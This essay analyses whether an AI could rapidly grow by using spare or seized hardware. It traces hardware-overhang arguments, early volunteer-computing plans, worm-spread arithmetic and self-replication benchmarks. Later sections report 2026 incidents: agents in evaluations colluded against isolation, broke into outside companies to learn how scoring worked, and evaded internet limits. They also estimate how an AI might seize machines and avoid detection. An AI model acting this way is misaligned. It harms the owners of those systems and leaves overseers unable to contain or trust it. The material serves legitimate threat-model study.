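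The idea also continued to appear without the name. Salamon (2011), a member of the Singularity Institute, gave four reasons why progress might be rapid after the first human-level AIs. One was that if AI is "software-limited", there may be enough hardware to run AIs far faster than humans by the time someone designs the software. She added that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

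The following year she and Luke Muehlhauser published a longer case for an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) say they will not assume that Moore's law continues, that hardware determines progress in software, or that faster computers necessarily think faster. Their case therefore doesn't depend on an overhang, though one might happen. *Computing overhang*, a LessWrong wiki article that cites their paper and uses a slightly different name for the idea, argues that a designer could reach general intelligence by a completely different process from the one that produced the brain. That is a reason to expect more efficient algorithms, whether or not machines get cheaper.

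Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea part of a general account of takeoff speed. In that account, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by its resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because people can improve the system just by adding machines. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, says a project might grow by orders of magnitude through hardware purchases alone. If demand from AI then pushed up prices, manufacturers might quickly expand the total supply.

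A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objected that surpluses of hardware and of existing text both seemed "likely to have been used up already", and could happen only once. A one-time surplus can still matter a great deal if it multiplies an AI's resources by a hundred. But after the AI has used it, any further improvement has to come from somewhere else, such as the AI's own research.

### Better algorithms and unread text

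People also use "overhang" for algorithmic improvements that nobody has found yet. One contributor to the discussion of *Taboo compute overhang* proposed the term "post-AGI compute overhang", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. The term refers to the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and the smarter system that a better design would produce with the same computing power.

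Better algorithms reduce the ratio's denominator, the computing power needed to run the AI, after the software already works. If an AI begins with an overhang of 1 and finds a way to run on a hundredth of the computing power, it can run a hundred copies, as many as it could have run after a ten-year delay in software. But it first has to find the better algorithm, which requires research and the waiting for experiments that Sandberg described, whereas copying a program onto spare machines requires access to them.

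An AI might do that research quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems automate AI research, the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Such an explosion could happen without any spare chips, so evidence that chips are scarce does not rule it out.

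Existing text also differs from spare hardware. Bostrom thought an AI might improve very quickly by reading what humans have already written. But once it has read a book, a second copy is no use to it, whereas a second computer is as useful as the first. Today's language models get much of their ability from training on text, so by the time one works, it has already used a lot of the text that Bostrom's AI would still have had to read.

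Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses the word for both, and for the factories as well. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games, and people could easily use them to train language models. Chip factories could switch to new designs, and huge amounts of text were already in digital form. So the commenter who thought these reserves were probably used up in 2014 seems to have been wrong. According to the essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but that took around four years because manufacturers had to make most of the chips. Factory capacity speeds up progress over years, while an overhang in the strict sense is available on the day the program works.

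### Chips that pile up during a pause

In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for building AGI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), he considered four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI with slow or fast takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest, partly because short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". This is close to Sandberg's option of removing the software limits early, though Sandberg thought that was probably impractical.

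The term confused some readers. In the comments on a LessWrong copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader pointed out that companies could still greatly increase the computing power they used. AGI that came very soon would therefore arrive while plenty of hardware was available, which looked like a large overhang. Another replied that Altman probably meant the effect of waiting, since after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader agreed but distinguished ten years of continued research from ten years in which everyone stops and then builds AGI almost at once. Algorithms improve along with chips only if research continues, so AGI built right after a pause would need more chips than AGI built after ten years of research.

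The usual argument against a pause uses a somewhat different ratio, the computing power a company could put into its next training run relative to what it used in its largest run so far. During a ban on large runs, chips accumulate and improve, so when the ban ends, a company can skip several model sizes that it would otherwise have built and studied first. If the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, it would grow by about 26 percent during a six-month pause, 2.5-fold during a two-year pause, and tenfold during a five-year pause. The recent thousandfold growth in total AI capacity is much faster. At that rate, the stock of chips would more than double in even six months, if companies kept buying them.

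Investors might stop building data centres during a pause. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, by the asset manager Invesco, concludes that a real slowdown would threaten one of the two main sources of growth in computing demand, and so the construction boom itself, although Invesco expected the episode to be short-lived. If construction stops, fewer chips will accumulate than the simple calculation suggests. A pause that also limited chip production would prevent much of that accumulation.

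An AI Impacts analysis looked for similar overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples, according to *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*, a machine-written summary on Pulse Augur. This is only weak evidence against the argument, since people have rarely stopped developing a technology while its most important input kept getting cheaper.

Critics of Altman's version mostly doubted that it justified hurrying. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). On his account, the aim is to spend as long as possible with AIs a little smarter than humans before anyone has much smarter ones. If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will need giant computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide.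 If they don't, a moderately intelligent AI could find those improvements and quickly become much smarter without anyone noticing. This argument is about untapped algorithms, and it would hold even if the supply of chips never grew.

Alexander was sceptical of the plan. Going faster now gives up guaranteed time for safety research in exchange for a slower period later that might not happen. The plan also depends on companies becoming much more careful when the stakes are higher, and on governments responding sensibly. The safety researchers he had talked to said existing models already kept them busy.

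A year later, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed to a conflict with Altman's own actions in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Lovely did not expect him to get it, but noted that one percent of the sum would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he wanted to reduce. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not a surplus, so a company training at the limit of a larger supply still has an overhang near 1, but this would hold only until the training run ended.

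Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of AI. They argue that if building an AI takes more computing power than running one, the end of training will free a large amount of hardware to run fast copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the training hardware could run on the order of a million copies at once. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computers might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made a thousand faster AIs possible. Yudkowsky therefore no longer needs the surplus he pointed to in 2001 to argue for a fast takeoff, which puts him closer to P1 than to P2.

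By July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, Altman was talking about slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. In 2023 he had cited society's need to adapt as a reason to prefer AGI early. His earlier argument counts against his later position, unless the slowdown also restrains the supply of chips or is too brief to matter. The 2023 document had already proposed that leading companies might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

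Supporters of pacing distinguish it from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine. How much overhang pacing creates depends on what it restricts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers limits on computing power, limits on automated AI research, and a rule that companies hold back finished models for longer tests. Limiting the size of training runs lets chips accumulate if production continues. Limiting automated research mainly leaves algorithms undiscovered. Delaying release creates neither kind of overhang, because companies keep training and can use their new models internally in the meantime.

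### Hardware that is owned, busy and expensive

AI hardware in 2026 is in use, unlike the idle machines in the simple picture of an overhang. In the spring, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that the price of renting an H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen by about 30 percent since November. Anthropic was limiting access to its models at busy times, and there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. If someone wrote the first human-level program in such a market, there might be no overhang.

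Higher rental prices alone make little difference. If rent rises 30 percent, the same budget buys 23 percent less computing power, which is a small loss compared with the factors of 10 to 10,000 in the table. A program that can do the work of a skilled employee may also earn enough to outbid the current users. Availability is the larger problem, because nobody can rent chips that the current users won't give up, at least until existing contracts end or chip production catches up with demand.

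Ownership matters more, because it makes the overhang different for different people. *Taboo compute overhang* argues that forecasters should consider the hardware a laboratory uses and could choose to use, instead of the world's supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives figures for OpenAI. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for its customers and experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44 percent of its computing power, equivalent to about 220,000 GPUs, for inference, the running of finished models.

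All of those GPUs were busy, but OpenAI could have moved them to a much better program within days if it was willing to disappoint its customers. A small research group with the same program and no GPUs would have had to find a seller. So for the same world supply of hardware, the overhang can be large for the company that owns the hardware and almost zero for an outsider. It depends on how much hardware the holder of the program can redirect, which includes busy machines as well as idle ones, though the idle ones are easiest to redirect.

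An AI that seized computers would not be limited by their price or ownership, but it would still matter whether the computers were already in use. A home PC in 2001 was idle for much of the day, and its owner might not have noticed an extra program running on it. A company renting H100s by the hour would probably notice fairly soon if its own work stopped.

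## Taking over machines on the internet

An AI can use an idle home PC only if it can run its own program there. In 1999 this was already possible without breaking in, because millions of owners would agree to it. A plan to borrow networked machines came before P3, the premise that an AI can take control of them.

### Borrowed machines

The model for borrowing computers was SETI@home, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 May 1999. Volunteers installed a program that ran when their PC was idle. It fetched a piece of radio telescope data, searched it for signals from other civilisations, and sent back the result. GIMPS, an older project, used volunteers' machines in the same way to look for large prime numbers.

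The Extropians were discussing which of the two to join when Sasha Chislenko asked whether anyone knew of a distributed computation that "would actually be useful". Yudkowsky answered on 16 May that you couldn't run Elisson, his planned seed AI, this way, but you could run a "planetary EURISKO". Everyone would write rules of thumb for it, and on the first of each month all their spare computing time would go to one problem, such as the stock market, a new theorem or a circuit design. People would donate the time in exchange for a licence to use the software.

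In August Spike Jones suggested pooling the list's volunteer machines to speed progress towards the Singularity, in a message that Hal Finney quoted. Brian Atkins liked the idea and wanted people with urgent work to be able to pay for priority, which might eventually produce a large market in computing time. Yudkowsky warned that in such a market seed AIs would be "too expensive to run" unless there was a tradition of running charity projects on a fixed day each month.

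By October Yudkowsky was imagining the seed AI itself on the volunteer network. The timeline he hoped for, posted to the list in *>H* (Yudkowsky, 1999), includes a monthly Planetary Computing Day, when people give all the planet's spare computing time to a charity. The Singularity Institute asks for the day in January 2008, and the people who run the scheme all happen to be singularitarians. At 9 a.m. Eastern time the AI gets past its last bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself wholesale. An hour later it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened, with "no time to panic".

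The volunteers in this story lend their machines for what they take to be another test of an AI. The institute's press release mentions "self-understanding" but is otherwise full of technobabble, and nobody uses the word "Singularity". The institute gets the computing power lawfully, but the scheme depends on the owners not knowing what it is for.

### Why Yudkowsky dropped the plan

The timeline is dated 18 October 1999. On 6 December, while discussing Blue Gene, a very large supercomputer IBM had just announced, Yudkowsky mentioned that he had given up on running distributed over the internet and now hoped someone would build massive supercomputers and rent them out. He therefore changed his mind within about seven weeks, shortly before he announced *The Plan to Singularity* in *SITE* on 1 January (Yudkowsky, 2000).

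Earlier drafts of the plan called for running the "Last Program", the seed AI that was supposed to reach superintelligence, across the internet. The published version gives two reasons for abandoning this. The first is fear of protest and regulation. Running a program on millions of private machines requires publicity, and Yudkowsky thought a crippling law was much less likely if the project could avoid publicity.

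The other reason was that an internet run created too many opportunities for things to go wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he had junked "large, carefully polished sections" of a draft once he saw this, in a passage about building a "solid operation", one that does not need extraordinary luck or effort to succeed. He did not list what could go wrong, but the October timeline suggests several possibilities. The custom of a computing day has to catch on, its organisers have to be sympathetic, and the press has to be bored. A hostile foundation and the American National Security Agency both have to notice nothing, or notice too late.

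Neither reason rules out assembling the machines, and SETI@home soon showed that it could be done. *SETI@home* (2002), the project's own account by David Anderson and colleagues, reports an average output of about 27 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second over the year from July 2001. This was nearly four times the speed of ASCI White, and close to what Grace's conversion gives for Moravec's estimate of the brain. So by 2001 one project had borrowed about as much computing power as a brain has, on the lowest of the usual estimates.

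The project needed more than three million sign-ups to reach that speed, though. At the 10^9 ops that Bradbury assumed for a networked machine, three million PCs should have supplied 3 × 10^15, about a hundred times what the project received. Many volunteers had stopped running the program, and the rest ran it for only part of the day. A seized machine might contribute more, since its owner wouldn't know about the program and so wouldn't lose interest in it. Still, multiplying the number of computers by their speed is likely to overestimate what an AI would get from them.

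The published plan kept a smaller version of the planetary Eurisko, called the Planetary AI Pool, through which AI programs on ordinary PCs would exchange useful rules and bits of code. Yudkowsky did not expect it to start a takeoff, because it would apply enormous computing power to "tweaking bits of code" with no more intelligence than a single machine could support. He also worried that it might find all the easy improvements in its first two days and nothing after that.

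### Paying for idle time

Yudkowsky supposed that selling a PC's spare time might earn its owner only "a couple of bucks a month". Some companies were already trying to create such a market. *Coarse-Grained Agoric Computing*, an item on the Foresight Institute's website, describes an Australian company, ProcessTree Network, that planned to pay towards people's internet bills if they ran a program like SETI@home's.

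At two dollars a month each, ten million PCs would cost about $670,000 a day, or $2 million for three days. That is almost exactly Yudkowsky's budget for renting a supercomputer, and it would nominally buy 10^16 ops, about a hundred times what the same money would have bought from IBM. He had feared that a market would price seed AIs out, but at the price he guessed, idle PCs would have been a bargain. However, nobody had ten million of them to offer, and SETI@home's experience suggests that most would have supplied far less than their nominal speed.

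The question of what would attract that many owners came up again in September 2007, in an SL4 thread called *Scenario for early hard takeoff*. Discussing a proposed program that would spread over the internet, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked, "What induces them to download and install the thing? To trust the thing?"

Daniel Burfoot (2007) suggested offering free storage. Users would upload their photos and films, and the system would compress them to save space and keep copies on many machines so that none got lost. Compressing a file well requires predicting its contents, and another subscriber had argued that strong compression of arbitrary data was equivalent to AI. A machine that became good at compressing faces would receive more pictures of faces and improve further, while another specialised in cars. People would also store programs, and since the shortest description of a program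 is usually its source code, the system would have to learn to reconstruct the source code from the program. Burfoot thought the data might be even more useful to the system than the computing power.

This gives people a reason to install the program, but it does little to answer Goertzel's second question. Someone who hands over family photographs has to trust the system more than someone who lends a processor to search for radio signals. Users would also have agreed only to store files, so if the system became intelligent, they could fairly object that nobody had asked them about hosting a developing mind.

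### From borrowing to breaking in

By May 2001 Yudkowsky was again counting the internet's computers as available to an AI, but now without their owners' consent. He described this computing power as "poorly defended", a phrase he credited to Leitl and Peterson. In August 1999 he had told Leitl that the Singularity would need a planetary computing network, some open-source seed AI code, and a laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex left online "with what humans call 'security'". In that earlier scenario, volunteers supplied the computers and the AI broke into only the laboratory.

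In his message of 25 May 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that if someone created a seed AI immediately, the internet's existing computers would probably either be enough for a hard takeoff or be too little to do anything except "hum around". He thought both outcomes ruled out a slow singularity. This leaves out the possibility that seized machines make an AI somewhat more capable, but it then needs months of further work or more hardware. The likelihood of that middle case depends on how much computing power the AI could seize.

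The idea that a program could grow by taking over machines was familiar from fiction. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a national computer network and that nobody can remove. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to get into mainframes. The program moves from one mainframe to the next, hides from the operators, and becomes intelligent as it gains memory and processing time. In *True Names* (1981), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, two people take over much of the world's computing power and find that their minds have grown with it.

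Engineers soon borrowed Brunner's word for a much tamer kind of program. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), by John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, described programs that looked for idle machines on the office network at night and spread a computation across them. Xerox owned all the machines, but one worm still went wrong overnight, and staff arrived to find crashed computers all over the building. These first worms were designed to use spare computing power, as the seed AI was supposed to do, whereas the famous worms that followed mostly just spread.

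*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" may "wake up". Although this route is easy to confuse with seizure, it doesn't involve a program breaking into machines. The network and its users become the intelligent entity together, and Vinge groups this with ways of amplifying human intelligence, separately from building an AI. Because there is no break-in, firewalls would not prevent it, and a network full of unprotected machines would not make it more likely.

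In another passage of his essay, which is closer to P3, Vinge argues that people could not confine a fast AI by restricting its contact with the outside. A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would have a year to think for every half minute of theirs, and could devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. This passage is about how an AI gets out of its first machine, which it would have to do before it could take over others.

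Later fiction combined these ideas with volunteer computing networks. The narrator of a story in *Communications of the ACM* is a mind that lives on the web and gets past most security measures. It runs on unused computing time and calls SETI@home "such a good model" for doing so.

### One machine in a thousand

In his reply of 27 May 2001, Robert Bradbury made the only attempt in that thread to quantify the seizure of machines. He estimated 10^16 ops for a human and 10^19 for the net, so the AI would have to take one machine in a thousand, and each would have to be reachable from the internet and vulnerable. He thought most machines were behind firewalls, and although vulnerable ones existed, he doubted that "you can get to them".

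Bradbury's count of ten billion machines was far too high. The Internet Software Consortium, which surveyed internet addresses twice a year, found about 126 million hosts in July 2001. This is an imperfect count of computers, because the survey missed many machines inside company networks and several home PCs might take turns using one dial-up address, but it is much more accurate than Bradbury's. The table repeats his calculation with this number and three estimates of the human brain's computation.

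| Ops for one human | Machines needed | Share of 126 million hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 100,000 | 1 in 1,260 |
| 10^16 (Bradbury) | 10 million | 1 in 13 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom) | 100 million | 4 in 5 |

With Bradbury's own figure for a human, his correction makes his case about eighty times stronger. If the AI could reach half the machines, nearly one in six of those would have to be vulnerable. With Bostrom's figure, the AI would need almost everything connected to the internet. Someone who accepted Moravec's figure could still easily believe that an AI could seize enough machines, since it would need only one in 1,260, a smaller share than Bradbury had required.

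Seizing every machine on the internet would also have yielded less than the phrase "enough computing power" suggests. All 126 million hosts, at 10^9 ops each, come to about 1.3 × 10^17 ops. That equals 1,260 human brains by Moravec's estimate, roughly a dozen by Bradbury's, and just over one by Bostrom's. If Bradbury was right about the brain, even the whole internet would have provided little computing power for the trial and error on copies that he thought self-improvement required.

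Bradbury's evidence about security was weaker than his arithmetic. He inferred how careful companies were from his own precautions, which he had taken after a break-in. But people are probably more careful just after a break-in, and many companies turned out to be careless.

### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm spread across the internet on 19 July 2001, less than eight weeks after Bradbury's email. In *Code-Red*, David Moore, Colleen Shannon and Kimberly Claffy (2002) used the traffic that infected machines sent to unused addresses to count more than 359,000 computers infected in under fourteen hours. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited a month earlier, but many machines still lacked the patch when the worm became active again on 1 August.

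The 359,000 machines were about one in 350 of the hosts in the survey, nearly three times the share that Bradbury doubted anyone could reach. But he had overestimated the number of machines, so the share mattered less than he thought. At 10^9 ops each, 359,000 machines equal 3.6 people on Moravec's figure, 3.6 percent of one person on Bradbury's, and 0.36 percent on Bostrom's. Bradbury was too optimistic about security, but on his own estimate of the brain, he was right that the AI would fall short.

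A capable attacker could probably have taken over more machines than Code Red did. The worm exploited a single weakness in a single product, whereas an AI that wrote good code might have found other weaknesses and exploited several at once. Even so, by Bradbury's figure, the AI would have needed to take over about 28 times as many machines as the worm did.

The comparison looks different if it starts from the AI's own cluster instead of a human brain. A hundred PCs in the programmers' room have 10^11 ops. An AI that added Code Red's machines would have nearly 3,600 times as much. At one doubling every 18 months, its builders would have had to wait almost eighteen years to be able to buy an equal improvement. That increase might be decisive for an AI that already worked well on the cluster, even without the computing power of a human brain, if it could use the machines.

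Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, was smaller than Code Red but spread much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. No administrator could have responded in that time. On speed, the worms therefore strongly support P3, because seizing machines need not delay a hard takeoff by more than a day.

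But the counts measure access, not the usable computing power an AI would need. An infected machine had run a small piece of someone else's code at least once. The researchers did not measure how much of the machine's processor or memory the code could have used, or for how long before the owner switched it off.

Slammer also spread quickly because it was only a few hundred bytes long. A seed AI would be far larger. If each machine needed a 100-megabyte part of it, which would fit in the memory of a typical PC of 2001, the transfer would take about four hours over a 56-kilobit modem. If every machine with a copy sent it to one new machine in each round, the AI would spread from a hundred machines to Code Red's total in twelve rounds, or two days. That is too slow to escape notice but still fast enough to count as a hard takeoff, and machines on office networks could have received their copies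 much sooner.

Bradbury pressed hardest on the scenario's need for secrecy. Yudkowsky had supposed that a newborn AI might get nanotechnology within a day or two if it could spend millions of dollars "without tipping anyone off". Bradbury replied that this required a program smart enough to handle the money without being detected, and he doubted that such a program was close. The worms were noticed almost at once. Slammer produced so much traffic that within about three minutes it was slowing its own spread, and it disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. An AI could spread more quietly by spreading more slowly, but defenders would then have more time, and every additional machine would bring another owner who might notice something.

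### The world's hardware

Fifteen years later, *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) described the theft of most of the world's computing hardware as one of the first steps in the "classic" story of an AI takeover. In that story, the theft turns an AI as intelligent as a "super-proficient hacker" into one of the main things happening on Earth.

How many human-level minds the world's hardware could run depends on the estimate used for the brain's computing power. AI Impacts roughly estimated the world's computing capacity at the end of 2015 at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). The estimates Grace had collected for the brain vary widely. At 3 × 10^13 FLOPS, her conversion of Moravec's estimate, all the hardware on Earth could run between 7 million and 50 million human-level minds. At Kurzweil's 10^16, it could run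 between 20,000 and 150,000. At 10^25, the top of her range, it could run less than a thousandth of one.

An AI that took over every machine on the internet in 2015 would have added less than one percent to the world's population of minds, even on the lowest estimate of the computing power a mind needs. A few million tireless copies of a brilliant hacker, all working towards one goal, could still matter more than the same number of people, and fast hardware might run fewer minds at higher speed. On the middle estimate, though, the AI would gain a workforce the size of a large company's, which is a lot to gain from a break-in but far short of doubling the world's population of minds.

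The AI also could not take all of this hardware without consequences, because most of it was in phones, home computers and company servers that people relied on. If payment systems and telephone networks stopped because the AI was using their processors, people would try to switch the machines off. The AI would also depend on the power stations and networks that those computers helped to run. The amount it could keep for long is probably closer to the idle share of the total, which SETI@home's volunteers had found hard to collect.

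### AI systems that reach other computers

For most of this period, nobody could test P3 with an actual AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has since tested parts of it. In *RepliBench*, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computers, copying the model out of where it is stored, installing the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. They wrote 20 groups of tasks to measure these abilities in controlled settings.

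The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in 9 when they used only the hardest tasks. It did well at renting computers from cloud providers and at copying out models with simple protection. It had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive attempts to remove them. Black and colleagues concluded that current models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute gave success rates on its replication tests of about 5 percent for models from 2023 and more than 60 percent for the best models from 2025.

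These models are several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about what a model could do in late 2026. The tests also measure each ability separately. A system with a 60 percent chance at each of four steps has a 13 percent chance of completing all four, if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each. With unlimited tries the odds improve considerably, unless a failed attempt alerts someone. Much of what the institute tested was closer to Yudkowsky's second plan than to seizure, since a model that rents computers with money it has obtained does not need to break into them.

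In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into real computers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software published by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

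These incidents confirm the narrowest reading of P3. AI agents can get into other people's machines without being told to, and can cooperate in large numbers while doing so. Some of those machines belonged to companies with security staff, which is further evidence against Bradbury's confidence in corporate caution.

However, the agents did not use the machines as the seed AI was supposed to. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation scored participants. The software on the 15 systems was a program that a model had written, not a copy of the model, so it resembled Code Red in that respect. As of early October 2026, no public report appears to describe an agent copying its own model onto machines it had broken into and running there.

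The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, reported that in September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. This was the closest case to borrowing computing power, because the agent used someone else's computers for some of its thinking, although a different model produced the answers.

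## Whether scattered machines could work as one mind

P4 depends on whether an AI that had taken over thousands of PCs could think with them at all. James Rogers and Yudkowsky argued about this on 27 and 28 May 2001, while Bradbury was estimating how many machines the AI would need.

### The exchange of May 2001

Some jobs divide easily among computers. A PC running SETI@home could work on its piece of telescope data for hours without communicating with any other PC. Rogers thought few problems were like this, and that most would lose performance if spread over the internet. As indirect evidence, he argued that processors would have developed differently over the previous decade or two if scattered processors on slow links could do the work of closely connected ones. He also said that protein folding, the process by which a protein takes its shape, might be intractable in practice even with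 every computer on the internet.

Protein folding later provided some evidence for each side. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, became the largest collaborative computation so far, peaking at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Scattered PCs were therefore useful for part of the problem. But it was DeepMind's AlphaFold that predicted protein shapes accurately, in 2020, by learning from known structures instead of simulating the folding. Its better algorithm solved a problem that more hardware had not, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but it was trained on closely connected chips, as Rogers would have advised.

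Yudkowsky first replied with an analogy. If humans had evolved to write code, they might think it impossible to model a moving three-dimensional world from trillions of incoming photons, which people do all day. He suggested that distributed programming looks hard to humans for a similar reason, and that a mature seed AI would find it fairly easy.

Rogers answered that this missed the point, because even if the AI could move itself onto the internet, the move might make it less capable. He wrote that as programmers add machines to a distributed system, its performance rises to a peak and then declines. Slow networks and complex problems make the peak come sooner, and an AI on the internet "would peak very early indeed". He argued that a seed AI would know enough to do this calculation and would probably stay where it was. He asked Yudkowsky to explain how an AI could get around such limits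 "without invoking magic".

Rogers did not need to dispute P3. He thought some firewalls might keep out even an AI, but that it could ignore them because enough other machines were poorly protected.

Yudkowsky then suggested that a mind might use a slow network by splitting off many independent packages of work and returning to them a second, a minute or an hour later. This would not enlarge its "largest high-speed thought", but it would allow large, very slow thoughts or a huge number of small, fast ones. He agreed that distributing a human brain over the internet would slow it down, but said a seed AI could take full advantage of the computing power once it had changed the character of its thinking.

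Rogers was not persuaded. He wrote the next day that many algorithms cannot be transformed to be usable on a network like the internet, where one can have any two of "scalability, integrity, stability" but not all three. This resembles a conjecture by the computer scientist Eric Brewer, presented in 2000 and proved by others in 2002, that when a network loses messages, a system cannot both answer every request and guarantee up-to-date answers. Rogers assumed that an AI could not give up integrity or stability, so it would have to sacrifice scalability. He estimated that a task which took a basement cluster a day might take years over the internet. He thought an AI could still grow there, but so slowly that a better-engineered rival would overtake it, "probably unnoticed".

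He also pointed to the market, where nobody offered distributed versions of some applications even though many buyers wanted them to run faster. This is decent evidence that human programmers could not adapt those applications in 2001, but weaker evidence about a program that could redesign itself, which is what Yudkowsky had been discussing from the start.

In his last message on the subject, Yudkowsky said that Rogers seemed to imagine an AI as one big algorithm, such as a large search tree or neural network. He said a real AI would have many components, and could rewrite the ones that ran badly on the internet and keep the rest on a single cluster. The only thoughts that would not suit this arrangement, he said, were those in which many operations work on a wide set of data and nobody can predict which of them will need to communicate with each other immediately.

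Hal Finney thought that nobody could yet know who was right. He agreed with Rogers that only a small fraction of problems suited the net, but also with Yudkowsky that someone might design a mind that did. AI programs of the time might run badly on scattered machines, but they came nowhere near human intelligence, so their performance was weak evidence about how a human-level program would run. Finney's view seems to me the best supported of the three, because the calculation Rogers offered to settle the matter, though it used well-understood mathematics, required an algorithm that nobody had.

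Ben Goertzel was the only participant who reported having tried to spread an AI system across scattered machines. His group had designed Webworld, a companion to its AI system Webmind, to use computing power from all over the internet, but had only "crudely prototyped" it. He was confident that some parts of a digital mind would suit the net very well and others would not. Conversation, perception and some kinds of logical reasoning need fast sequential steps, so they belong on a supercomputer or a fast cluster. PCs with a constant, fast connection could evolve populations of small procedures, checking with a central server how good each one was. PCs on modems could do more limited tasks, such as searching through log files for better settings for the main system.

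### Measuring the delay

Yudkowsky put part of his case in terms of S, the ratio of communication delay between parts of a system to the time one part needs for one step. If S is 1, a message arrives one step after it leaves. If S is a million, the receiving part has to do a million steps before the message reaches it, or wait. Yudkowsky credited the measure, with a question mark, to Anders Sandberg. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a paper about planet-sized computers known as "Jupiter brains", defines it as:

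S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

A brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and a neuron takes about 0.001 seconds for one step. That gives S = 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1. For a computer network, the measured delay is easier to use because messages also spend time in routers and queues. *Fermi Paradox and Transcension* (Sandberg, 2012) puts the delay for long-distance internet messages at about 100 milliseconds. A fast cluster network might need 10 microseconds.

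| System | Delay | Time for one step | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Cluster of 1 GHz PCs | 10 microseconds | 1 nanosecond | 10,000 |
| 1 GHz PCs on the internet | 100 milliseconds | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |

By this measure the internet is a hundred million times worse than a brain, but the basement cluster that Rogers recommended is already ten thousand times worse. Any AI that ran well on the cluster would already have given up the brain's close coordination, and its parts would have to run ten thousand steps without communicating. Moving to the internet would multiply that number by another ten thousand, which is a large difference but still one of degree.

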